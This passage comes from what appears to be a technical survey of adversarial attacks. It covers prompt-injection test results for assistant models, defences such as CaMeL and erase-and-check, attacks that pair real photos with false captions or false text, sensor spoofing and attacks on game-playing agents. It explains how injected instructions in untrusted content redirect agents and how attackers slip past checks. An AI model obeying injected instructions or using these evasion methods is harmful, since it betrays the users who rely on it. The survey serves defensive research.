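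Opus 5's system card, the developer's report on its tests of the model, also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% with 95% confidence, and real attackers don't choose attacks at random. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection evaluation it includes. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports gains in cheaper models too.

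In OpenAI's tests, the source of the text still mattered. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by another OpenAI model. Attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average when the instructions were inside content that the model was processing as an agent. The other two versions of GPT-5.6 showed smaller differences, at 3.32% and 2.94%. The direct and indirect tests used different attacks, so their results are not strictly comparable, but the gap fits the view that prompt injection is a problem of authority. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

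### Why the system cannot just ignore the untrusted part

A system that threw away all untrusted content would never follow an attacker's instruction. It also couldn't summarise an email or look up an opening time on a web page, so it would meet the second condition of the property but fail the first.

Some published defences come closer to this than their scores suggest. Wang and colleagues observe that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely, which favours defences that isolate or reject whatever the assistant reads. Real users also ask for things like "set up this program by following its installation guide". This authorises the assistant to follow some of the guide's instructions, so a defence that blocks them all also blocks the task. Their benchmark, AgentPI, covers five kinds of task in which the right action depends on what the assistant finds. None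 of the eight defences they tested on it was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Some that restrict the assistant's actions cost up to three times as much to run, and others refused so early that complex tasks became impossible.

CaMeL, a defence from 2025, uses a more careful separation. It turns the user's request into a program before the system handles any untrusted content. That content can then supply values, such as a date or an address, but it cannot add steps to the program. According to McHugh and colleagues, CaMeL solves 77% of AgentDojo tasks with security guarantees, against 84% for an undefended system. That loss is modest given the guarantee, but the guarantee covers only which actions the untrusted content can trigger. If an attacker's invoice contains a false amount, the system may copy it into its summary. A task like following an installation guide is also hard to write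 as a fixed program in advance, because the steps come from the document.

*Dyslexify* (2025) defends against words added to images by finding and suppressing the components of CLIP that respond to written text, with no retraining. This suits a system that only has to recognise objects, but it would be dangerous in a car that has to read signs such as "no left turn". *QuISE* (2026) takes a narrower approach and edits image content that is irrelevant to the user's query. Writing on a box of apples is irrelevant if the user asks what fruit it contains, but if the user asks the price, an attacker's false price label is as relevant as the real one, and relevance gives no basis for removing it.

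### Certificates for short insertions and small patches

Defenders return to bounded attacks when they want to prove that a defense works. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who adds tokens to a harmful request so that a safety filter lets it through. The paper's method, erase-and-check, deletes possible insertions from the prompt and runs the filter on the full prompt and every resulting version. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

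The proof relies on one of the versions being the original request, which is the case whenever the attacker added no more tokens than the limit allows. If the filter flags the original request, the system therefore rejects the prompt, whatever the attacker added. So the system is guaranteed to catch at least as large a share of harmful requests under attack as the filter catches without one. With a limit of 20 tokens added at the end, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee detection of more than 90% of harmful requests.

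The number of versions depends on where the attacker may insert tokens. For a received prompt of 100 tokens, it grows as follows.

| What the attacker may add | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| one block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| up to 3 tokens in scattered positions | 166,751 |
| up to 20 tokens in scattered positions | more than 10²⁰ |

More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass every one. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the system would reject 2% of harmless prompts with 21 checks and 84% with 1,811. The real increase is smaller because the checks run on similar versions of the same prompt, so their false alarms are not independent.

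The certificate covers attackers who add tokens to a harmful request without changing it, but not those who reword it. It is less suited to prompt injection. An attacker who writes a web page can include thousands of tokens, far more than erase-and-check could handle. The filter also judges whether a text is harmful, and an injected instruction may be harmless in itself. For example, "Forward the latest invoice to this address" is a normal request from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's email, and erasing tokens does not reveal who wrote it.

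For images, the limit applies to the size of a patch. PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) classifies the image many times, masking a different area each time. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever it is. If all the answers agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each masked image that produced a minority answer and tries a second mask in every position, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same under all the second masks, the system returns it. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

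If the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch within the size limit can change PatchCleanser's result. The defense rejects a wrong minority answer because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right answer. If the wrong answer is in the majority, the image whose first mask hides the patch still gives the right answer. That answer stays the same under every second mask, so the defense returns it. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

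A label covering 1.5% of a photograph can fall outside that guarantee because of its shape. On a photograph of 1000 by 1000 pixels, a 2% square is about 141 pixels wide, so a label 300 pixels long doesn't fit inside it. The smallest upright square that contains the label covers 9%. A defender can choose masks that fit long labels, but has to guess the shape and angle in advance. A guarantee against one patch also doesn't cover the eight copies of a word that Goh and colleagues pasted on each photograph. Finally, the proof requires the classifier to be right when a mask hides any area the size of the patch. A dog is usually still recognisable with part of it covered, but the question about the apples can't be answered without seeing the price, so no certificate of this kind is possible once a mask is large enough to hide the tag.

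## When the attacker exploits contradictions between modalities

An attacker can mislead a multimodal model by pairing a real photograph with a real caption from a different event. The attacker alters neither the photograph nor the caption, and each is harmless alone. The attack works because of how the model combines its inputs.

### How a model combines its inputs

A multimodal model processes its inputs in three steps, which Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write as

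$$Z_i=E_i(X_i),\qquad Z=f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1,\dots,Z_n),\qquad Y=g(Z)$$

Each input $X_i$ has its own encoder $E_i$, which turns it into vectors $Z_i$. The fusion function combines these vectors into a joint representation $Z$, and the last part of the model, $g$, produces the output $Y$ from $Z$.

Many current models fuse modalities inside a language model. Gemma 3, for example, represents a picture as 256 vectors and processes them in one sequence with the words. Attention, which lets each position in the sequence draw on the others, mixes information from the picture and the text. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) compares eight designs. Emu3 turns a picture into tokens from the same vocabulary as its text, while Llama 3.2 keeps the picture out of the sequence and reads it through separate attention layers. None of these designs requires the inputs to agree, so the model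 gives an answer even when they conflict.

The usual way to extend the bounded problem to several modalities is to give each one its own perturbation and its own budget:

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n} L\big(F(X_1+\delta_1,\dots,X_n+\delta_n),\,Y_{\text{true}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $F$ is the whole model. The budgets have to be separate because a pixel change of 0.03 and a change of three words have no common scale. For text, the plus sign stands for replacing tokens or shifting the vectors that represent them. The formula covers attacks that combine a small change to the picture with a small change to the question, neither of which would be enough alone. An evaluator who perturbs one modality at a time would miss these attacks and overstate the model's robustness.

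However, the formula limits each part separately and has no term for whether the parts belong together. It also assumes that the starting inputs match and have one correct output, $Y_{\text{true}}$.

### Genuine parts, false combination

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) gives several real cases of authentic photographs with misleading captions. One photograph shows a 2020 parade in Amish Ohio in support of the president. People later shared it with the claim that over 200,000 Amish voters had registered in Pennsylvania to vote for Trump in 2024. The paper also cites a report covering 49 fact-checking organisations, in which out-of-context media were the most common kind of visual misinformation in 2026, ahead of manipulated and AI-generated images.

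In those cases somebody wrote a false caption, but an attacker doesn't have to write anything. *NewsCLIPpings* (Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach, 2021) presents a dataset of false pairs made from unaltered news photographs and captions. Software took a caption and used four methods to search for a convincing photograph from another story. It looked for the photograph that best matched the caption, the one with the most similar caption about different people and places, one of the same person in another context, and one of the same kind of scene at another event. For a caption about Angela Merkel in parliament, one method found a picture of Merkel at a summit.

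If an attacker combines the caption from one story with the photograph from another, there is no obvious original to measure the change from. The false pair differs from the first story by a whole photograph and from the second by a whole caption. To include it, a perturbation budget would have to allow an entire photograph or caption to change, and a budget that large also allows many pairs that are true.

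The image and text may not visibly contradict each other. *Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a modality conflict as a case in which the model's most likely answer from the image alone differs from its most likely answer from the text alone. This definition covers a picture of a blue sky paired with a passage that calls the sky grey. It doesn't cover the parade example, because a picture of Amish Trump supporters is compatible with a claim about Amish voters. That pair is misleading because of when and where the photograph was taken, which a model may be unable to learn from the picture or the caption.

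Even when the conflict is obvious, the correct output depends on the task. The model could rely on the image, rely on the text, report the conflict or decline to answer. Pan and colleagues argue that a diagnosis should be based on the scan rather than the patient's metadata, and that a car should act on what it detects on the road rather than on a risky navigation instruction. A fact-checking system should report the conflict, since choosing either source would hide it.

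Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Medical MLLM is Vulnerable*, paired medical images with questions that name the wrong type of scan or the wrong part of the body. The images cover 18 combinations of scan type and body part, such as brain MRI and chest X-ray. If someone submits a brain MRI and asks whether the chest X-ray shows pneumonia, both "yes" and "no" accept a false premise, so the model should point out the mismatch. Huang and colleagues note that such mismatches also occur in ordinary clinical work, through staff errors and differences in how institutions store their data. Handling them well is therefore useful even without an attacker.

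### A camera and a radar that disagree

Two distance sensors make the problem easier to calculate. Suppose a camera puts the vehicle ahead at 10 metres with a standard error of 1 metre, and a radar puts it at 20 metres with a standard error of 2 metres. A common way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each reading by one over the square of its standard error:

$$\hat d=\frac{10/1^2+20/2^2}{1/1^2+1/2^2}=\frac{15}{1.25}=12\text{ m}$$

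If both sensors are unbiased and their errors are independent, this is the most precise weighted average. Here it gives 12 metres, which fits neither reading because it is two standard errors from the camera's and four from the radar's. The result's calculated standard error is $1/\sqrt{1.25}=0.89$ metres, smaller than that of either sensor. That figure depends only on the sensors' stated precision, so it would be the same if the two readings were identical.

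A consistency check compares the readings before combining them. The difference is 10 metres, and its standard error is $\sqrt{1^2+2^2}=2.24$ metres, so the readings are about 4.5 standard errors apart. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, sensors that aren't under attack would disagree by at least this much about eight times in a million. The check should therefore raise an alarm, but it can't identify the false reading. The radar may be under attack, or a pattern like the projected checkerboard described earlier may have distorted the camera's reading. Always acting on the shorter distance would let an attacker make the car brake at will, while always acting on the longer one could cause a collision.

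An attacker can also stay below the alarm threshold. If the check allows differences of up to three standard errors, or 6.7 metres, an attacker who controls only the radar can move the combined estimate by 1.3 metres without an alarm, assuming the other sensor reads the true distance exactly. The camera is more valuable to attack because it is more precise and so has four times the weight. Under the same assumption, an attacker who controls only the camera can move the estimate by 5.4 metres.

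An attacker who controls both sensors can defeat the check by making them agree. If both report 20 metres when the vehicle is 10 metres away, the difference is zero and the combined estimate is wrong by 10 metres. Adding sensors helps only if the attacker does not control them all. When each sensor can measure the distance by itself, one uncompromised sensor is enough to reveal a large disagreement, but a majority vote finds the right value only if the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors.

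*Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) calls the "fewer than half" condition the fundamental assumption behind methods that return a single estimate. Its own method needs only one uncompromised sensor at any time, because it returns a set of possible states guaranteed to include the true one. For the camera and radar, that set would be "near 10 metres or near 20 metres", which reports the conflict. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that a single exact answer is possible with more than half the sensors under attack, but only if the system meets extra conditions.

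Consistency checks are more limited when a sensor measures only part of the system's state. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them under attack. Sensors 2 and 3 fit one state, sensors 4 and 5 fit another, and sensor 1 fits both. Although the attacker controls only a minority of the sensors, nothing in the readings shows which pair is false. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) explains that, in general, a consistency check finds no error if the attacker changes the readings to exactly those that another possible state would produce.

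Someone who chooses both a photograph and its caption is like an attacker who controls both sensors. Random mismatches are easy to catch. Luo and colleagues found that CLIP picked the right news photograph for a caption out of five candidates 97.39% of the time. They then used CLIP's own scores to select harder pairs, so that the false photograph matched the caption at least as well as the real one in half the cases. CLIP chose the real photograph over the false one 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

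Training on these pairs helped only a little. On a mixture of all four kinds, a version of CLIP trained for the task correctly classified 70% of the genuine pairs and 50% of the false ones. A version given only the photographs was right 53% of the time. A detector given only the captions can't be right more than 50% of the time, because every caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a false one.

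Better detectors also use evidence from outside the picture and caption. Sniffer, the system in the experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, checks whether the picture contradicts the caption and then searches for evidence about the claim. On the NewsCLIPpings benchmark, it correctly identifies 86.9% of false pairs and 91.8% of genuine ones. Half the pairs in that benchmark are false, a higher share than in ordinary news. If one pair in a hundred were false, fewer than 10% of Sniffer's alarms would be correct at these rates. *MiD-VLM* (Prasad and Chakravarthi, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.968 for a detector that judges picture and caption together. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of false pairs caught. The score comes from the validation part of a single dataset, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who searched for pairs that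 fool it.

### Which source models follow

Most experiments on conflicting inputs measure which source determines the answer. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) took 5,500 questions about images and added one of three texts to each: a correct description, a false description that supported a wrong answer, or an unrelated passage. They tested ten models, warned them that the text might contain errors, and counted the answer supported by the image as correct. The table gives results for everyday photographs. The last column covers cases where the model gave different answers from the image alone and from the text alone, and leaves out replies that matched neither.

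| Model | Accuracy without added text | Accuracy with false text | How often it followed the text over the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 50.1% | 25.5% | 82.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". Telling the model to focus on the image barely helped. Qwen2-VL-7B followed the text at an average rate of 16.8% when told to focus on the text and 14.2% when told to focus on the image. Training on 1,000 examples, including some with false text, worked much better. It raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy with false text from 28.7% to 71.3% and lowered its accuracy with correct text from 92.3% to 87.6%.

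In one task, which resembled a real attack, the models had to identify a web page's brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. A phishing site can insert another company's name into that code. Misleading code lowered the accuracy of Molmo-7B-D, an openly available model, from 87.4% to 41.4%, but did not lower GPT-4o's accuracy.

An attacker can also write the text to persuade. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested 11 models with false text that used repetition, apparent logic, claims of authority or emotional appeals. Performance fell by 48.2% on average.

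Pan and colleagues show that the balance can shift quickly. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer open model, increasingly blurred versions of the images along with text that supported a different answer.

| Image | Correct from the image alone | Image's answer, with conflicting text | Text's answer, with conflicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 85.4% | 47.3% | 42.2% |
| light blur | 84.1% | 40.0% | 49.3% |
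| medium blur | 77.4% | 14.1% | 74.0% |
| strong blur | 65.1% | 3.2% | 84.7% |

Medium blur lowers the model's score by only eight points when the model sees the image alone. With conflicting text, the same blur lowers the share of answers that follow the image by 33 points. An attacker who controls the text and can also supply a slightly degraded photograph therefore has a much stronger attack than testing blur or conflicting text alone would show.

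Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, explain such shifts with a rule that resembles sensor fusion. They measure how strongly a model prefers the text's answer to the image's answer by the logarithm of the odds, $s$, and predict it as

$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

The evidence from the text is $e_T$, the evidence from the image is $e_V$, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it sees either. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ show how much the model relies on each source. Suppose the model has no prior preference, a passage alone would make it favour "grey" by 20 to 1, and a photograph alone would make it favour "blue" by 10 to 1. With both weights equal to 1, the log-odds for "grey" are 3.0 − 2.3 = 0.7, or odds of 2 to 1. If the text's weight is only 0.6, the log-odds are −0.5 and the model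 favours "blue". There is no answer halfway between the two colours, so the conflict lowers the model's confidence instead.

Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on cases with at most one degraded source, then predicted the results for cases with both degraded. The rule explained 69% to 86% of the variation in four open models. A rule in which the model follows the more confident source did much worse, so the models seem to combine evidence from both sources.

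A model can show "blind faith in text" without giving text more weight than images. Qwen3.5-4B gives text only about two thirds of the weight it gives images, but on one set of photographs it still leaned towards the text because the evidence it drew from the text was 2.9 times as strong. The passage states the answer outright, while the model has to work it out from the picture. This favours an attacker, who can make a false statement as explicit as they like. But Barua and colleagues made the models choose between two answers and treated neither as correct, so their results don't show whether a model would have reported the conflict if given the option.

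Models do not always prefer text. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, removed the text's advantage by using pictures of written passages instead of photographs. They gave 13 models one passage as text and another as an image, each supporting a different false answer. On one of their two datasets, changing the order of the inputs reversed which one eight of the models favored overall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the text about five times as often as the image when the text came last, and the image nearly seven times as often as the text when the image came last. Deng and colleagues had found the opposite effect in Phi3.5, which relied on text more when the text came first. Evaluators should therefore test both orders, because an attacker who can choose the order will use whichever works better.

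Models can also ignore an image when it contradicts the answer they would give without it. Vankadaru and DuTell used pictures that contradict a common association, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept only cases in which the model gave the expected answer without the image. With the image, 11 open models gave the answer it supported in 64% to 82% of cases. Blurring the image or choosing a stronger association lowered that share for nearly all the models.

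They also tested three recent commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. These gave the answer that matched the image 83% to 91% of the time when a crop showed the surprising object, but 30% to 51% of the time with a random crop of the same size. Under the additive rule, false text is most dangerous when it agrees with what the model already expects, because both then add up against the image.

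### A cross-modal attack with an ordinary budget

Some attacks cross modalities but still fit the bounded formulation. *GapAttack* (Sawai and Zhou, 2026) changes a photograph so that an encoder such as CLIP places it close to a phrase the attacker chose, for example "A photo of a" followed by the name of an unrelated object. The target is text, but the attacker changes only pixels, by at most 32/255 each. The attacker knows the encoder's parameters but not which systems use its output.

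Images and texts occupy separate regions of CLIP's shared space, even when they have the same meaning. Sawai and Zhou found that moving an image as close as possible to the target phrase did not always produce the best attack on systems that write captions. They therefore added a second term to the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \langle\theta(x+\delta),\,t\rangle+\lambda\,\langle t-\theta(x+\delta),\,\hat g\rangle$$

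Here $\theta(x+\delta)$ is the encoder's vector for the altered image, $t$ is its vector for the target phrase, and $\hat g$ points from the average image towards the average text. The first term moves the image closer to the phrase in meaning, and the second keeps it on the image side of the space. On 350 ImageNet photographs, the attack made CLIP choose the target out of 1,000 classes every time. When the attack was used on one captioning system, the target was among the ten classes closest to the caption in 57.4% of cases, compared with 44.0% without the second term.

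This attack has a given starting image, a perturbation, a norm, a budget and a fixed target, so the standard search and reporting methods apply. The budget is four times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, but that affects only how visible the change may be. A mismatched news pair has none of these elements. The two attacks also need different defences. In a test on another encoder, JPEG compression reduced the attack's best captioning success from 56% to 35%, because it disturbs fine changes to the pixels. Compression does not help when a genuine photograph is paired with a caption from the wrong event.

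An attacker could pair a photograph with a false caption and also perturb the photograph. A perturbation that moves the photograph towards the caption in CLIP's embedding space would raise the similarity score that a CLIP-based consistency check relies on. Tests of such a check should therefore let the attacker both choose the pair and perturb the photograph.

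## When the attack takes several steps

An attack on a model that classifies a photograph is over once the model answers. But a robot, a game-playing program or an assistant that uses tools keeps observing and acting, and each action changes what it observes next. If a delivery robot turns into the wrong corridor, it makes its next decision from there, using what its camera shows of that corridor.

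Such a system is usually described as a Markov decision process. At step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the system picks an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The system's policy, $\pi$, is its rule for picking actions. The sequence of observations and actions in one run is the trajectory, $\tau$.

The bounded problem needs two changes to fit this setting. Instead of one perturbation $\delta$, the attacker chooses a policy $\alpha$, which picks each move using whatever the attacker has seen so far. And instead of a wrong answer, the attacker aims for a condition on the whole run, $\Phi(\tau)$, which is 1 if the attack reached its goal and 0 otherwise:

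$$\max_{\alpha\in\mathcal{A}}\;\Pr\big[\Phi(\tau)=1\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contains the policies that the threat model allows. If the run has one step and $\alpha$ can only pick a point in a norm ball, the problem reduces to the standard norm-bounded one.

The condition has to cover the whole run because a run can succeed despite a wrong step and can fail even when every step is acceptable. A robot that takes a wrong corridor and turns back may still deliver on time. An assistant with a limit of 1,000 euros per payment can empty the account by making ten payments of 900 euros, each within the limit.

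### A budget at every step

The closest extension of the bounded problem lets the attacker perturb the input at every step, with the bound applied to each step separately. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) tested this on programs that play Atari video games from the screen image. All three training methods produced vulnerable programs, though two seemed to produce more resistant ones. Attacks designed against one program also worked on others trained for the same game.

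*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this setting as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the true state is $s$, the attacker shows the agent a false state $\hat s$ from an allowed set $B(s)$, usually an L-infinity ball around $s$. The agent chooses its action based on $\hat s$, but the action takes effect in $s$. For example, a car with a false GPS reading steers as if it were somewhere else, and may hit a wall near its real position.

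For a fixed policy, the lowest expected reward that an attacker can force from state $s$ onwards satisfies

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for one step, and the factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Because $\tilde V$ appears on both sides, the formula accounts for everything that follows from each perturbation. The best attack may therefore include an action that does no immediate harm but leads to a state from which the agent can't recover.

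The attacker in this formula is a function of the state. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows the function to be random, and in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) the attacker is a learned policy.

Defence is less straightforward here than in classification. Zhang and colleagues describe a toy environment with three states. The policy that is best without an attacker gets no reward once an attacker makes the states look like one another, while choosing actions at random still gets some. They also prove that, under attack, sometimes no single policy is best from every starting state.

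The experiments used Atari games, where the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 in every frame, and simulated walking robots, where a budget limited changes to the normalised sensor readings. The robust agents were trained with a penalty that applied when a false state in $B(s)$ would change their choice of action.

| Task and budget per step | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Robust agent, no attack | Robust agent, attacked |
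|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, 1/255 | 21 | −21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway, 1/255 | 34 | 0 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,168 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Humanoid, 0.075 | 5,271 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The attack took the Pong agent from winning every point (a score of 21) to losing every point (−21) by changing each pixel by at most one intensity level in an ordinary image file. As with images, the direction of the change matters, since the ordinary Hopper robot still scored 2,915 points under random noise with the same size limit.

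Plain adversarial training, the standard defence for image classifiers, mostly failed. A Pong agent trained with attacks on half its frames won by an average of only 10 points when it wasn't attacked, and it still lost every point under attack. The robust agents did much better, but their scores under attack are upper bounds, because a stronger search for attacks might lower them.

Zhang and colleagues justify their penalty with a bound on how much reward an attacker can take away:

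$$\max_{s}\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\;2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}\,D$$

$V$ is the value without an attacker, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step in absolute value, and $D$ is the most that any allowed perturbation can shift the agent's action probabilities. The bracket grows roughly with the square of the planning horizon. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, total reward is at most 100, but the multiplier of $D$ is 19,802. The bound is then useful only if $D$ is below about half a percentage point. With $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold rises to about 5.5 points. So the formula is a good reason to penalise changes of action, but it guarantees very little over long horizons.

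A stronger guarantee is possible when certificates cover every step. Suppose the policy is deterministic and no allowed perturbation changes its action in any state that an unattacked run can reach. The first action is then the same with or without the attacker, so the second state is also one that an unattacked run could reach. The same reasoning applies to each later step, so the attacker never changes an action. The argument fails if even one step lacks a certificate. If certificates cover 99% of the steps in a run of 1,000, there are about ten steps where the attacker might change the action, and after the first change the agent may be in states that nobody has checked.

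### Small steps and large effects

Suppose that an attacker pushes a vehicle 0.01 metres off its path at each step, and that the vehicle's own dynamics multiply any existing deviation by 1.1. The deviation $e$ then follows

$$e_{k+1}=1.1\,e_k+0.01,\qquad e_{50}=0.01\times\frac{1.1^{50}-1}{1.1-1}\approx 11.6$$

The fifty pushes add up to half a metre, yet the vehicle ends up 11.6 metres off its path. The multiplier decides the result:

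| Multiplier per step | Deviation after 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.50 m |
| 1.05 | 2.1 m |
| 1.1 | 11.6 m |

With a multiplier of 0.9, the vehicle steers back towards its path, and the deviation never exceeds 0.1 metres however long the attack lasts. At a multiplier of 1.1, halving the attacker's budget would only halve the deviation, to 5.8 metres, while lowering the multiplier to 1.05 instead would cut it by more than four fifths. The per-step budget alone is therefore a poor guide to the harm.

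The first ten pushes account for 7.2 of the 11.6 metres, because the dynamics have the longest time to amplify them. An attacker who can interfere only briefly has the most effect by acting early, at least in a system like this one. In other systems the best moment may come later. Zhang and colleagues mention work by Lin and colleagues in which the attacker chooses a few time steps and lures the agent towards a particular state.

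A slow attack can also stay below an alarm threshold. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes software agents that revised attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them, each in response to the other. Some early attacks made the robot fall by falsifying its motion sensor readings, and the defence learned to handle them. A later attack biased the measured turning rate by less than the defence's threshold. Another raised the robot's reported progress towards its goal slowly enough to pass a speed check. Position drift sent the robot off its route.

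A hypothetical bias of only half a degree per second in each reading would turn a robot 30 degrees off course within a minute if it corrected its heading by that sensor alone. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, it would then be about 15 metres to the side of its route.

All 16 runs without an attack reached the goal, while 30 of the 40 runs with an attack and no defence failed. The defence helped little against attacks that had succeeded without it, as only 11 of 90 defended runs reached the goal. Against attacks that had done no harm without the defence, only 14 of 30 defended runs reached the goal. The combination of attack and defence therefore seems to have caused failures that neither caused alone, and testing the defence only on runs without an attack would not have revealed them.

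### Many tries

Repetition helps an attacker even when nothing carries over from one try to the next. If each try succeeds with probability 2%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx 0.64$$

To keep the attacker's chance over 50 tries below 5%, the defender would need a rate of about 0.1% per try.

Tries may not be independent, as the results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggested. If 2% of tasks are always vulnerable and the rest never are, 50 tries at the same task do no better than one. But an attacker who learns from failures can do better than independent tries would. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that rewrites injected instructions until they get past the defence, notes that the attacker "always moves last". It also counts one success as enough, which is right when a single unauthorised payment would do the harm. The two defences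 that performed best, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where the arguments of an assistant's tool calls may come from and do not try to recognise malicious text.

### An opponent that only makes legal moves

The state-adversarial model assumes that the attacker can falsify what the agent sees, but most real attackers can't. A pedestrian, for example, can affect a car's camera image only by walking, standing or holding something up. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an attacker could still win just by acting in the same world as the victim.

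They used games between simulated robots. In one, a runner has to reach a finish line and a blocker has to stop it. The victim's policy was already trained and never changed, so from the attacker's side it was simply part of the world:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_v),\qquad a_v\sim\pi_v(\cdot\mid s)$$

$T$ gives the next state from both players' actions, and the victim's action $a_v$ comes from its policy $\pi_v$. Because the victim's policy is fixed, the two-player game becomes an ordinary one-player learning problem. The attacker only needs to play against the victim and doesn't need to see its parameters.

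A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the trained attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner failed to get past. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from the runner. With the position hidden, the runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, although it did worse against a normal blocker. The attacker had therefore won because the runner could see its position. Blockers that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of the time, so strange behavior alone was not enough to win.

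Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it, but a new attacker then found another way to win, by physically interfering with the runner. A sceptic could still say that the victims were already weak, because these simulated robots were well below human ability.

### The Go experiments

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) answered that objection with an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid of points and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and then searches ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits per move, and with 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

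The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the parameters. Its own network started with random parameters and learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a normal program assumes its opponent plays as it does. Since a random player never beats KataGo, training began against an early, weak version and moved to a stronger one each time the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. The last stages increased the amount of search KataGo did.

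The first attacker trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. KataGo had trained under these rules, but a Go player may call the win a technicality, because people would agree to remove the attacker's hopeless stones before counting. Wang and colleagues therefore barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. This stopped the attack completely, and they trained a second attacker.

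The second attacker wins without the passing trick, by luring KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounding the ring and capturing it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often changes its estimate only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing restriction | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
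| none | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | no | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker also took a fair amount of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo.

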